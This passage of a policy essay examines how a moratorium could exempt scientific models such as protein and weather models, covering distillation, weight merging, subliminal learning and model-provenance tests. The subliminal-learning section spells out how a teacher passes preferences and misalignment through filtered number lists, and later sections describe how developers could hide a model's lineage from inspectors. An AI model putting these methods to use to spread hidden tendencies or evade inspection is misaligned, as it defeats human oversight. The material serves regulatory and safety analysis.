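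These runs were tiny compared with the training of a large exempt model, which might process trillions of protein tokens after its training on English ends. Such a model could lose much of its English. But O'Brien and colleagues found that suppressed knowledge took little training to restore, and the same may be true of knowledge lost this way. A regulator shouldn't rely on years of training on protein data to erase what a model learned from language.

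Whether the inherited language training makes a scientific model better is less clear. *Towards Applying Large Language Models to Complement Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) describes a study in which language models with up to 13 billion weights, fine-tuned on cell sentences, did worse at identifying cell types than scGPT, a model built for single-cell data. The Cell2Sentence models were much more competitive, but they needed large specialised datasets and expensive training in several stages. Starting from a language model did help with images in experiments by Rothermel and colleagues. A ban on inherited language weights would therefore hinder some scientific work, though it would not affect protein and weather models that start from random weights.

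### Learning from another model's outputs

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. In the simplest form, the teacher writes text and the student learns to predict it. Biologists already use this method, for example in BioReason.

The student can also learn from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A common penalty multiplies each of the teacher's probabilities by the logarithm of its ratio to the student's, then adds the results:

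0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.085

The penalty is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. Matching probabilities gives the student more information than a single chosen token would, because it also learns the probabilities the teacher assigned to the alternatives. Developers often use this method to make a small model from a large one.

An inspector who reads the training files may see no sign of the teacher model's influence. In one method that Tang and colleagues used, the student model wrote its own practice text and the teacher only supplied probabilities for each token, so the teacher's influence was in the training program rather than in any document.

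### Combining weights by arithmetic

Merging models doesn't use any training data. Suppose one weight in a language model is 1.0. Fine-tuning on chemistry raises it to 1.3 in one copy, and fine-tuning on conversation lowers it to 0.9 in another. A developer can add both changes to the original, 1.0 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 1.2, and do the same for every other weight. The merged model may have some of both skills. For a model with 7 billion weights, this takes a few tens of billions of additions and subtractions, a negligible amount of computing.

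Merging two models' weights works best when both were trained from the same earlier model. Networks that started from different random weights store similar abilities in different places, so averaging an unrelated protein model and chatbot would probably ruin the abilities of both. To add language to a protein model by merging, a company would most likely have to train the protein model from a language model's weights.

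### Preferences hidden in numbers

The most surprising evidence about inheritance comes from *Subliminal Learning*, which Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026. They showed that a model can pass on a preference through data that appear to have nothing to do with it. Van der Weijden and colleagues repeated the main experiment, which works like this:

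1. The researchers take a language model and give it a trait, for example with the instruction "You love owls."
2. This teacher continues lists of random numbers, such as "378, 232, 489".
3. A filter rejects any answer that contains something other than correctly formatted numbers.
4. A fresh copy of the original model, without the instruction, learns from the remaining lists.
5. The researchers ask this student for its favourite animal.

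The student names the teacher's favourite animal more often than a control student trained on numbers written without the instruction. Cloud and colleagues also trained students on computer code and written reasoning, after filtering out explicit and subtle references to the trait. Besides favourite animals, they passed on misalignment, a tendency towards harmful behaviour that the developers don't want.

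In the repeat experiment, each teacher generated 30,000 lists, and the researchers used 10,000 that had passed the filter. The effect appeared again in Qwen2.5-7B, sometimes strongly. The control student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06% of answers, compared with about 78% for the student of a teacher told to admire Trump. Chess moves also carried preferences, though usually more weakly than numbers.

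Van der Weijden and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to tell the lists written by a panda-loving teacher from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. They also expected shorter numbers to weaken the effect, but it grew stronger when the teacher could use only single digits. Limiting data to a small set of codes therefore does not protect against this kind of transfer.

### Why the starting weights matter

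Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and student started from the same model, but not when they started from different ones. They also proved a theorem that helps explain this. Chauhan and Shah (2026) summarise it in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*: if the teacher and student had the same starting weights, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's on average.

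For example, suppose a network has two weights, *a* and *b*, and its output for a certain input is *a* + 2*b*. Training on some task has changed the teacher's weights by (3, 1), so its output for this input is 3 + 2 = 5 higher than the student's. The training program adjusts each student weight in proportion to the gap and to that weight's effect on the output. With a step size of 0.01, the student's weights change by 0.01 × 5 × (1, 2) = (0.05, 0.10).

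We can check whether this is towards the teacher by multiplying the matching changes and adding the products, which gives 3 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.10 = 0.25. A positive result means the student has moved partly in the teacher's direction. The result always equals the step size times the square of the gap, so no input can make it negative. If the teacher's weights changed because it learned to prefer owls, the student also moves slightly towards preferring owls. When the two models start from different weights, the gap also reflects those differences, and closing it could move the student in any direction.

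An experiment with handwritten digits shows that abilities as well as preferences can pass this way. Chauhan and Shah used a small network with ten outputs for the ten digits and three spare ones. A teacher and a student began with the same weights. The teacher learned to recognise digits, while the student was trained only on random noise, to match the teacher's three spare outputs. The student then recognised 54.3% of real digits, when guessing would give 10%. In another version, larger training steps moved the teacher much further from the starting weights. That teacher still recognised 94.8% of digits, but its student did no better than chance.

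The theorem covers only one small training step, and real training takes many. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) therefore followed the digit experiment through all its steps, using 100 sets of starting weights. The student's training pushed it very slightly towards recognising digits, but did so on 78% of steps, and average accuracy reached 55%. When they removed that push from every step, accuracy fell to 10%. A published countermeasure that only weakened the push left accuracy at 49%.

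### How far the effect reaches

Van der Weijden and colleagues found a smaller effect in Google's Gemma and almost none in Ministral-8B. Some student models became less likely to name the teacher's animal. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning comes from LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when all the weights could change. It also depended on the model receiving the same standing instructions in training and testing. One student model named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with matching instructions, 12.9% with no instructions, and 8.9% before training.

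Tang and colleagues have since found transfer even when training could change all the weights, so it doesn't require LoRA. They also found that it doesn't require the teacher and student to share starting weights. They ran thousands of experiments with numbers, mostly on small models, and counted how often a student was more likely than every control student to name the teacher's animal.

| Relationship between teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
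|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, which differ in design | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between unrelated models succeeds far more often than chance would predict, but the effect is usually small. The strongest cases in Pythia often came after long training that also harmed the student's language. Distillation from probabilities was more reliable and worked for 26 of 30 pairs of different models. However, those probabilities included animal names, and transfer dropped sharply when the researchers left these names out.

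In all these language experiments, the student models had already been trained on language, and what they acquired was a preference or a tendency. The experiments don't show that a protein model could learn English from numbers or amino acids. That seems very unlikely for a network that starts from random weights and has no language model among its ancestors.

The risk is greater for a scientific model built from a language model, because it already has the concepts that a hidden tendency would affect. If it then learns from protein sequences proposed by another model that started from the same weights, it also meets the condition under which transfer is strongest. An inspector could check every sequence, find only valid proteins, and still miss both a tendency acquired from the other model and anything learned about people in the earlier language training.

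### Comparing two sets of weights

Inspectors can test a developer's claim that a model started from scratch, most precisely by comparing its weights directly with those of the suspected original. Each layer of a network contains thousands of units in an arbitrary order. In two networks that started from different random numbers, similar units share positions only by chance, whereas a copy's units tend to stay in place during further training. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, match each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and calculate the probability that the positions would agree so well by chance.

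Researchers tested 21 language models in all 210 possible pairs and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. The test still worked on Llemma, a mathematics model that developers had trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2's original training, which is 37.5% as many tokens as Llama 2 was trained on. For related models, the probability of a chance match was often too small to represent in a computer's standard number format.

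An inspector may have many possible ancestors to check. At the usual 5% significance threshold, comparing an unrelated model with 1,000 language models would produce about 50 false alarms. At a threshold of one in a billion, the chance of even one false alarm would be about one in a million, and the test would still detect relatives like these.

The precise version requires both models to have the same design, and someone who deliberately alters the weights can defeat it. Zhu and colleagues built a second test that tolerates many such changes and can find a few copied layers inside a different model. It doesn't give an exact error rate, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs were close to what chance would predict. Neither test can show whether one model descends from the other or both descend from a common ancestor. Both tests also classify a distilled model as independent of its teacher,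 because the student's weights started from different random numbers.

Newer methods deal with particular changes to the weights. *SELF* (2025) reports that its test linked a merged language model, EvoLLM-jp-7B, to the models it came from. Pruning, which removes some of a model's weights, weakens several other tests, but *AttnDiff* (2026) found that similarity stayed at 0.9879 or above after pruning.

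### Comparing outputs

Sometimes inspectors can only send prompts to a model. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test whether a suspect model descends from another by giving both the same random prompts and counting how often they choose the same next token. They infer descent only if the two models agree significantly more often than the suspect model agrees with a set of unrelated models.

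On two collections with over 600 models in total, 90–95% of the relationships that the test reported were real, and it found 80–90% of the derived models. The test does worse when developers have retrained a model heavily or when the comparison models are badly chosen. With only four comparison models picked at random from a varied collection, fewer than 10% of the reported relationships were real. Most models in that collection were derived from others, so a larger share of the reported relationships would probably be false among laboratories that mostly followed the rules.

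This test assumes that the developer isn't trying to hide anything, as does *Stemma* (2026), a newer test that also needs the suspected ancestor's probabilities. This test would also be hard to use on an exempt model. A model that outputs only amino acids can't continue an English prompt, and its long scientific training is the kind of retraining that hides a relationship, so inspectors need the weights of exempt models.

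Distillation requires different tests. *Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) found that single answers barely revealed whether a model had learned from a particular teacher, but combining evidence from many answers perfectly separated 50 distilled models from 50 independent ones. The certified false-alarm rate depends on how many comparison models the inspector trains; with 50, it is about 2%. A teacher's owner can also mark its outputs in advance with a hidden statistical pattern (a watermark). *Watermark Basins* (2026) reports that its test for students of a watermarked teacher gave false alarms at about the rate expected from its chosen threshold.

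These methods test language models, so a student that learned only about proteins from its teacher might show none of the signs they detect. Each method also needs a suspected ancestor for comparison, so none would link an exempt model to a language model that a company had kept secret. A negative result therefore can't prove that a model is text-free.

### Extending the rule to ancestors and machine-made data

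The strict data-domain criterion already covers the training data of every model from which an exempt model's weights descend. It should also cover merging and machine-made data. An amended rule could exempt a model only if each of the following had learned solely from the listed scientific domains:

- the model itself
- every model that contributed weights to it, by copying or merging
- every model that wrote, selected or graded its training data, or supplied probabilities for it to match
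- every ancestor and teacher of those models

The last condition matters because checking only a model's immediate parent isn't enough. Llemma's immediate parent was CodeLlama, a programming model that descends from Llama 2. The third condition includes selection because a model can pass on a preference by choosing among existing examples. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that does this by scoring examples on how well they agree with a teacher model that has the preference.

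Much machine-made data would still qualify. Starting from ESM2 would not disqualify the many biological models built on it, because ESM2 was trained only on proteins. Weather simulators and the program that generated AlphaGeometry's training proofs follow rules that people wrote, and have no training data to inspect.

C2S-Scale would not qualify for the exemption, but its developers would need permission only for a very large further training run. The rule would also exclude a medical scanner whose labels came from a chatbot, and a model trained on papers restated by a weak AI, which is a case MIRI imagined. The scanner is much less worrying if it starts from random weights. Its developer could have doctors write the labels, or apply for an individual permit and let inspectors check a sample of the chatbot's labels against the scans.

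Honest developers need a way to prove that a model did not inherit weights from an undisclosed earlier model. Software generates random starting weights from a number called a seed. If a laboratory registers the seed and saves the starting weights before training begins, inspectors can regenerate the weights from the seed and check that they match the saved copy. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the training run used those weights, which the draft treaty's inspectors could do on site.

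A developer's description of a model's starting weights is not enough on its own, because even careful researchers make mistakes. Tang and colleagues found that some Pythia models released as having different starting weights had all started from the same ones.

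## How differently worded rules sort real models

Yudkowsky stated his exemption in part of a sentence. A rule that covers a model's ancestors and machine-made data takes a paragraph, and the extra length is justified only if it changes which models are exempt. The ten models below include scientific tools that campaigners for a halt want to keep, general models they want to stop, and some that are hard to place.

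| Model | Training data | Output | Starting weights | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast, a weather model | Four decades of weather records | Forecasts | Random | Below 10^22 |
| AlphaFold 3 | Molecular sequences and structures | Atomic coordinates | Random | 10^22 to 10^24 |
| ESM3, largest version | Protein sequences, structures and function keywords | Proteins and function keywords | Random | 1.07×10^24 |
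| Evo 2, largest version | DNA, with tags naming the type of organism | DNA | Random | 2.25×10^24 |
| RAD-DINO, a chest X-ray model | X-rays without reports | Numerical summaries | DINOv2, trained on internet pictures | Below 10^22 |
| CheXzero, a chest X-ray model | X-rays with radiologists' reports | Scores for how well an X-ray matches a phrase | CLIP | Below 10^22 |
| AlphaZero, a board-game player | Games against itself | Moves | Random | Below 10^24 |
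| Veo 3 | Video, sound and text | Video with speech | Not published | Not published |
| StarCoder | Programs and documentation | Code and English | Random | 9×10^22 |
| C2S-Scale | Lists of active genes, and biological text | Gene lists and English | Gemma 2 | About 2×10^24 |

The ranges are estimates based on the chips and training time that developers reported. AlphaZero's range includes its practice games, which Google DeepMind generated on 5,000 chips that do integer arithmetic. A limit that counted only floating-point operations would exclude nearly all of that computation. Almost all of C2S-Scale's total comes from Gemma 2, which Google trained on 13 trillion tokens.

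Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, most of these models wouldn't need an exemption. ESM3 and Evo 2 would, and so would C2S-Scale if the limit counts the compute used to train its base model. Veo 3 might also need one.

### Five wordings

The next table applies five possible rules to the same models. Speech counts as natural language, but code doesn't. Before the fourth rule, the condition on data covers only a model's own training. The fourth rule extends it to the training of any models it was derived from, and the fifth also withdraws the exemption if testing shows general ability.

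The last row is a hypothetical version of C2S-Scale whose developers trained Gemma 2 only on gene lists and blocked its English output. An asterisk marks an exemption that the rule's supporters would probably regret. A dagger marks a refusal or possible refusal that they would regret.

| Model | No language in data | No language in output | Both | Both, and text-free ancestry | All of these, and a backstop |
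|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| AlphaFold 3 | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| ESM3 | Unclear† | Exempt | Unclear† | Unclear† | Unclear† |
| Evo 2 | Unclear† | Exempt | Unclear† | Unclear† | Unclear† |
| RAD-DINO | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Unclear† | Unclear† |
| CheXzero | Refused† | Exempt | Refused† | Refused† | Refused† |
| AlphaZero | Exempt* | Exempt* | Exempt* | Exempt* | Exempt* |
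| Veo 3 | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| StarCoder | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| C2S-Scale | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| C2S-Scale, altered | Exempt* | Exempt* | Exempt* | Refused | Refused |

Only two purely scientific models, ESM3 and Evo 2, are certainly large enough to need an exemption. A strict official could refuse both because of a few labels, namely ESM3's function keywords and the Latin names, such as "Escherichia", in Evo 2's data. A list of permitted scientific labels would settle both cases and do more for science than any other change in the table.

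RAD-DINO's own training data contain no reports, but its ancestor DINOv2 learned from internet pictures, some of which must show text on signs and packaging. RAD-DINO would therefore fail a rule that required every ancestor to have learned only from scientific data. CheXzero needs language to work because it decides whether an X-ray shows pneumonia by comparing it with phrases such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", so only the output rule exempts it.

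AlphaZero qualifies under every wording, even though it plans by searching through future moves and Yudkowsky's exception would have ended when a model began to plan. A board-game player is harmless, but an agent trained the same way in a simulated warehouse would also qualify. The backstop wouldn't necessarily help, because AlphaZero uses a separate network for each game and none of them has general ability. Requiring that exempt models choose no actions during training would exclude both AlphaZero and the warehouse agent.

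Adding the output condition to the data condition changes none of the verdicts. Also requiring text-free ancestry catches only the altered C2S-Scale, which no one has built, and the backstop catches nothing more. The ancestry requirement and the backstop are precautions against models that developers might build to get around the rule.

### "Can easily be modified to exhibit"

A rule about finished models also needs to deal with later changes. The summary of the Sanders and Casar bill defines artificial superintelligence partly as a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities at or above the human level across a broad range of tasks. The bill applies this phrase to its permanent ban, not to its pause, which depends on compute. Drafters could adapt the phrase by denying the exemption to any model that someone could easily modify to exhibit general ability.

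This rule would work well against a model whose developer had only switched off its language output. The altered C2S-Scale would fail as soon as an inspector removed the block. Chameleon would fail a similar rule about pictures, because its picture output was so easy to restore.

Read literally, the clause would disqualify a protein model because a developer could easily use an adapter to connect it to a chatbot that writes emails. It would disqualify GenCast for the same reason. The clause should therefore count only ability that the exempt model itself contributes, which inspectors could measure with the scrambling test from Fang and colleagues.

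"Easily" also needs a numerical limit. One candidate is 10^22 FLOP, the level below which the draft treaty requires no approval. Trying to teach a model English with that much compute would cost an inspector about $45,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The inspector would also have to train a network with random weights in the same way, because 10^22 FLOP can teach a small network some English regardless of what it learned before. Only an advantage over the random network should count against the exempt model.

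Even a careful attempt can't rule out an easy modification, and a cheaper method might appear a year after the permit. That uncertainty would be hard on a developer facing prison or a company facing what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits the bill would ban. Adding whatever a system could easily become would make the definition broader still. A clause of this kind is safer as grounds for reopening a permit than as the definition of a crime.

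Another phrase in the summary, which would punish anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the prohibitions, suits a criminal law better. A prosecutor would have to prove what the developer intended, and internal emails about getting a chatbot past the inspectors would be good evidence. An honest laboratory whose model turned out to be easy to modify could lose its permit without anyone going to prison.

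### A third of the original compute

The EU has drafted a more precise test for modified models. Under European Commission guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes responsible for the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original.

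The Commission made the threshold relative because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute in a larger model. The same modification could therefore exceed a fixed threshold in a large model but not in a small one. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

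The threshold is deliberately high. The European Commission explains in its *General FAQ* that most fine-tuning will fall below it, and a spokesperson told The Stack that businesses making small changes shouldn't be unduly burdened. A high threshold is sensible for deciding who must write the documentation for a chatbot that was already general-purpose.

The threshold of one third of the original model's compute is far too high to catch a protein model that is taught English. For ESM3, a third is about 3.6×10^23 FLOP. Training ChatNT, including its adapter, took at most 1.1×10^21 FLOP, so a similar project with ESM3 could use more than 300 times as much compute and still fall below the threshold.

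The allowance also grows with the compute used to train the exempt model. A company that had trained a protein model with 5×10^24 FLOP could add almost 1.7×10^24 FLOP of language training before the modification counted. That is more than the moratorium would allow for training a new chatbot, and about as much as Alibaba used to train Qwen3-8B.

Another gap is that the threshold applies only to companies other than the original developer, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines. Any later training by the original developer, however large, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. This gap matters less in the EU than it would under a moratorium, because the original developer already has duties under EU rules. The original developer of a model exempted from a moratorium would have the weights, the chips and the best opportunity to cheat.

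The Commission's principle would work better than its fraction, because learning English very significantly changes a protein model's generality. A moratorium could keep the principle and replace the fraction with a simple rule that an exempt model loses its exemption as soon as anyone trains its weights on natural language. An inspector could check this by comparing the weights before and after. BioReason would pass because its developers froze Evo 2, but ChatNT would need a permit because its developers also trained the DNA model.

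Neither device helps much once anyone can download the weights. The EU's list of controlled exports doesn't currently include the weights of biological models. Qureshi and colleagues suggest adding these models to the list, but acknowledge that this wouldn't stop misuse inside the EU. A moratorium could make secure storage a condition of exemption for the largest models, but this would make it harder for universities to share their work.

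### What each condition costs

The conditions differ in what inspectors have to see, and the estimates of effort below are rough.

| Condition | What inspectors need | Likely effort | Science at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No language in output | The finished model's weights and code | Hours | Tools that answer in English |
| No language in data | All the training data, and the code that loads them | Days | Models trained on reports or papers, such as CheXzero |
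| Text-free ancestry | The starting weights, their history, and the weights of suspected ancestors | Days with good records, and perhaps no clear answer without them | Models built on language models, such as C2S-Scale |
| Backstop | Copies of the model during training | Weeks of specialist work | Long projects that could lose their permit halfway |

The output condition doesn't change which models are exempt once the data condition is applied, but it is a quick first check because, unlike the data condition, it requires only the finished model. If a supposed protein model has 30,000 English word fragments in its vocabulary, a regulator can deny the exemption without reading its training data.

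The backstop, which ends a model's exemption if it shows general ability, takes the most work to apply, and inspectors would have to invent much of the testing. They can't give Evo 2 an exam in English. They could use puzzles in DNA letters, but Evo 2 already solves some of the ones that Breslow and colleagues wrote. If any success at such puzzles counted as general ability, a DNA model that nobody considers dangerous would lose its exemption. It would be more reasonable to end an exemption only for useful performance outside the model's declared field. Versatility within the field shouldn't count, or ESM3 could lose its exemption for being good at several kinds of protein design.

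The law also has to specify what happens to a model that fails, because withdrawing an exemption doesn't affect weights that already exist. The agency that Sanders and Casar propose would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. An exemption could similarly let a developer keep a failed model in secure storage during an appeal and require the developer to delete it if the appeal failed.

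### A short rule or a layered one

A short rule is easy to check, which is why the Commission uses training compute despite calling it an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. A short rule is also harder for lobbyists to fill with exceptions, and the public can see whether officials are following it. Hopkins warns that case-by-case rulings may be inconsistent and come to resemble judge-made law.

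Suppose that each of the four conditions wrongly rejects 5% of harmless models and misses 30% of cheats, and that their mistakes are independent. Requiring all four conditions instead of one would raise the share of harmless models rejected from 5% to about 19% and reduce the share of cheats let through from 30% to less than 1%.

The mistakes wouldn't be independent. A company with a secret language model could falsify both its data records and its weight history, so the layered rule would catch fewer cheats than calculated. Harmless models would also often fail different tests for related reasons, such as the same labels, so the rule would probably reject fewer of them than calculated.

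Qureshi and colleagues also cite a 2023 warning that developers may exploit narrow definitions of which models a law covers. That risk is the main argument for layers, especially under a moratorium.

Very few scientific models have reached 10^24 FLOP. If only a handful of laboratories apply each year, inspectors can spend weeks on each one, and a laboratory that has spent millions of dollars on chips can afford to keep good records. At that level, the layered rule seems worthwhile, as long as the law lists permitted labels and doesn't treat honest mistakes as crimes.

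If the limit later fell to 10^22, many university groups would need exemptions, and the same procedure would overwhelm everyone involved. A short rule would suit those smaller models better. It would exempt a model if its training data and that of its ancestors contained no natural language apart from listed labels. Laboratories could certify this themselves, and inspectors could check a random sample. Some laboratories would cheat without being caught, but each would gain less because its model would be much smaller.
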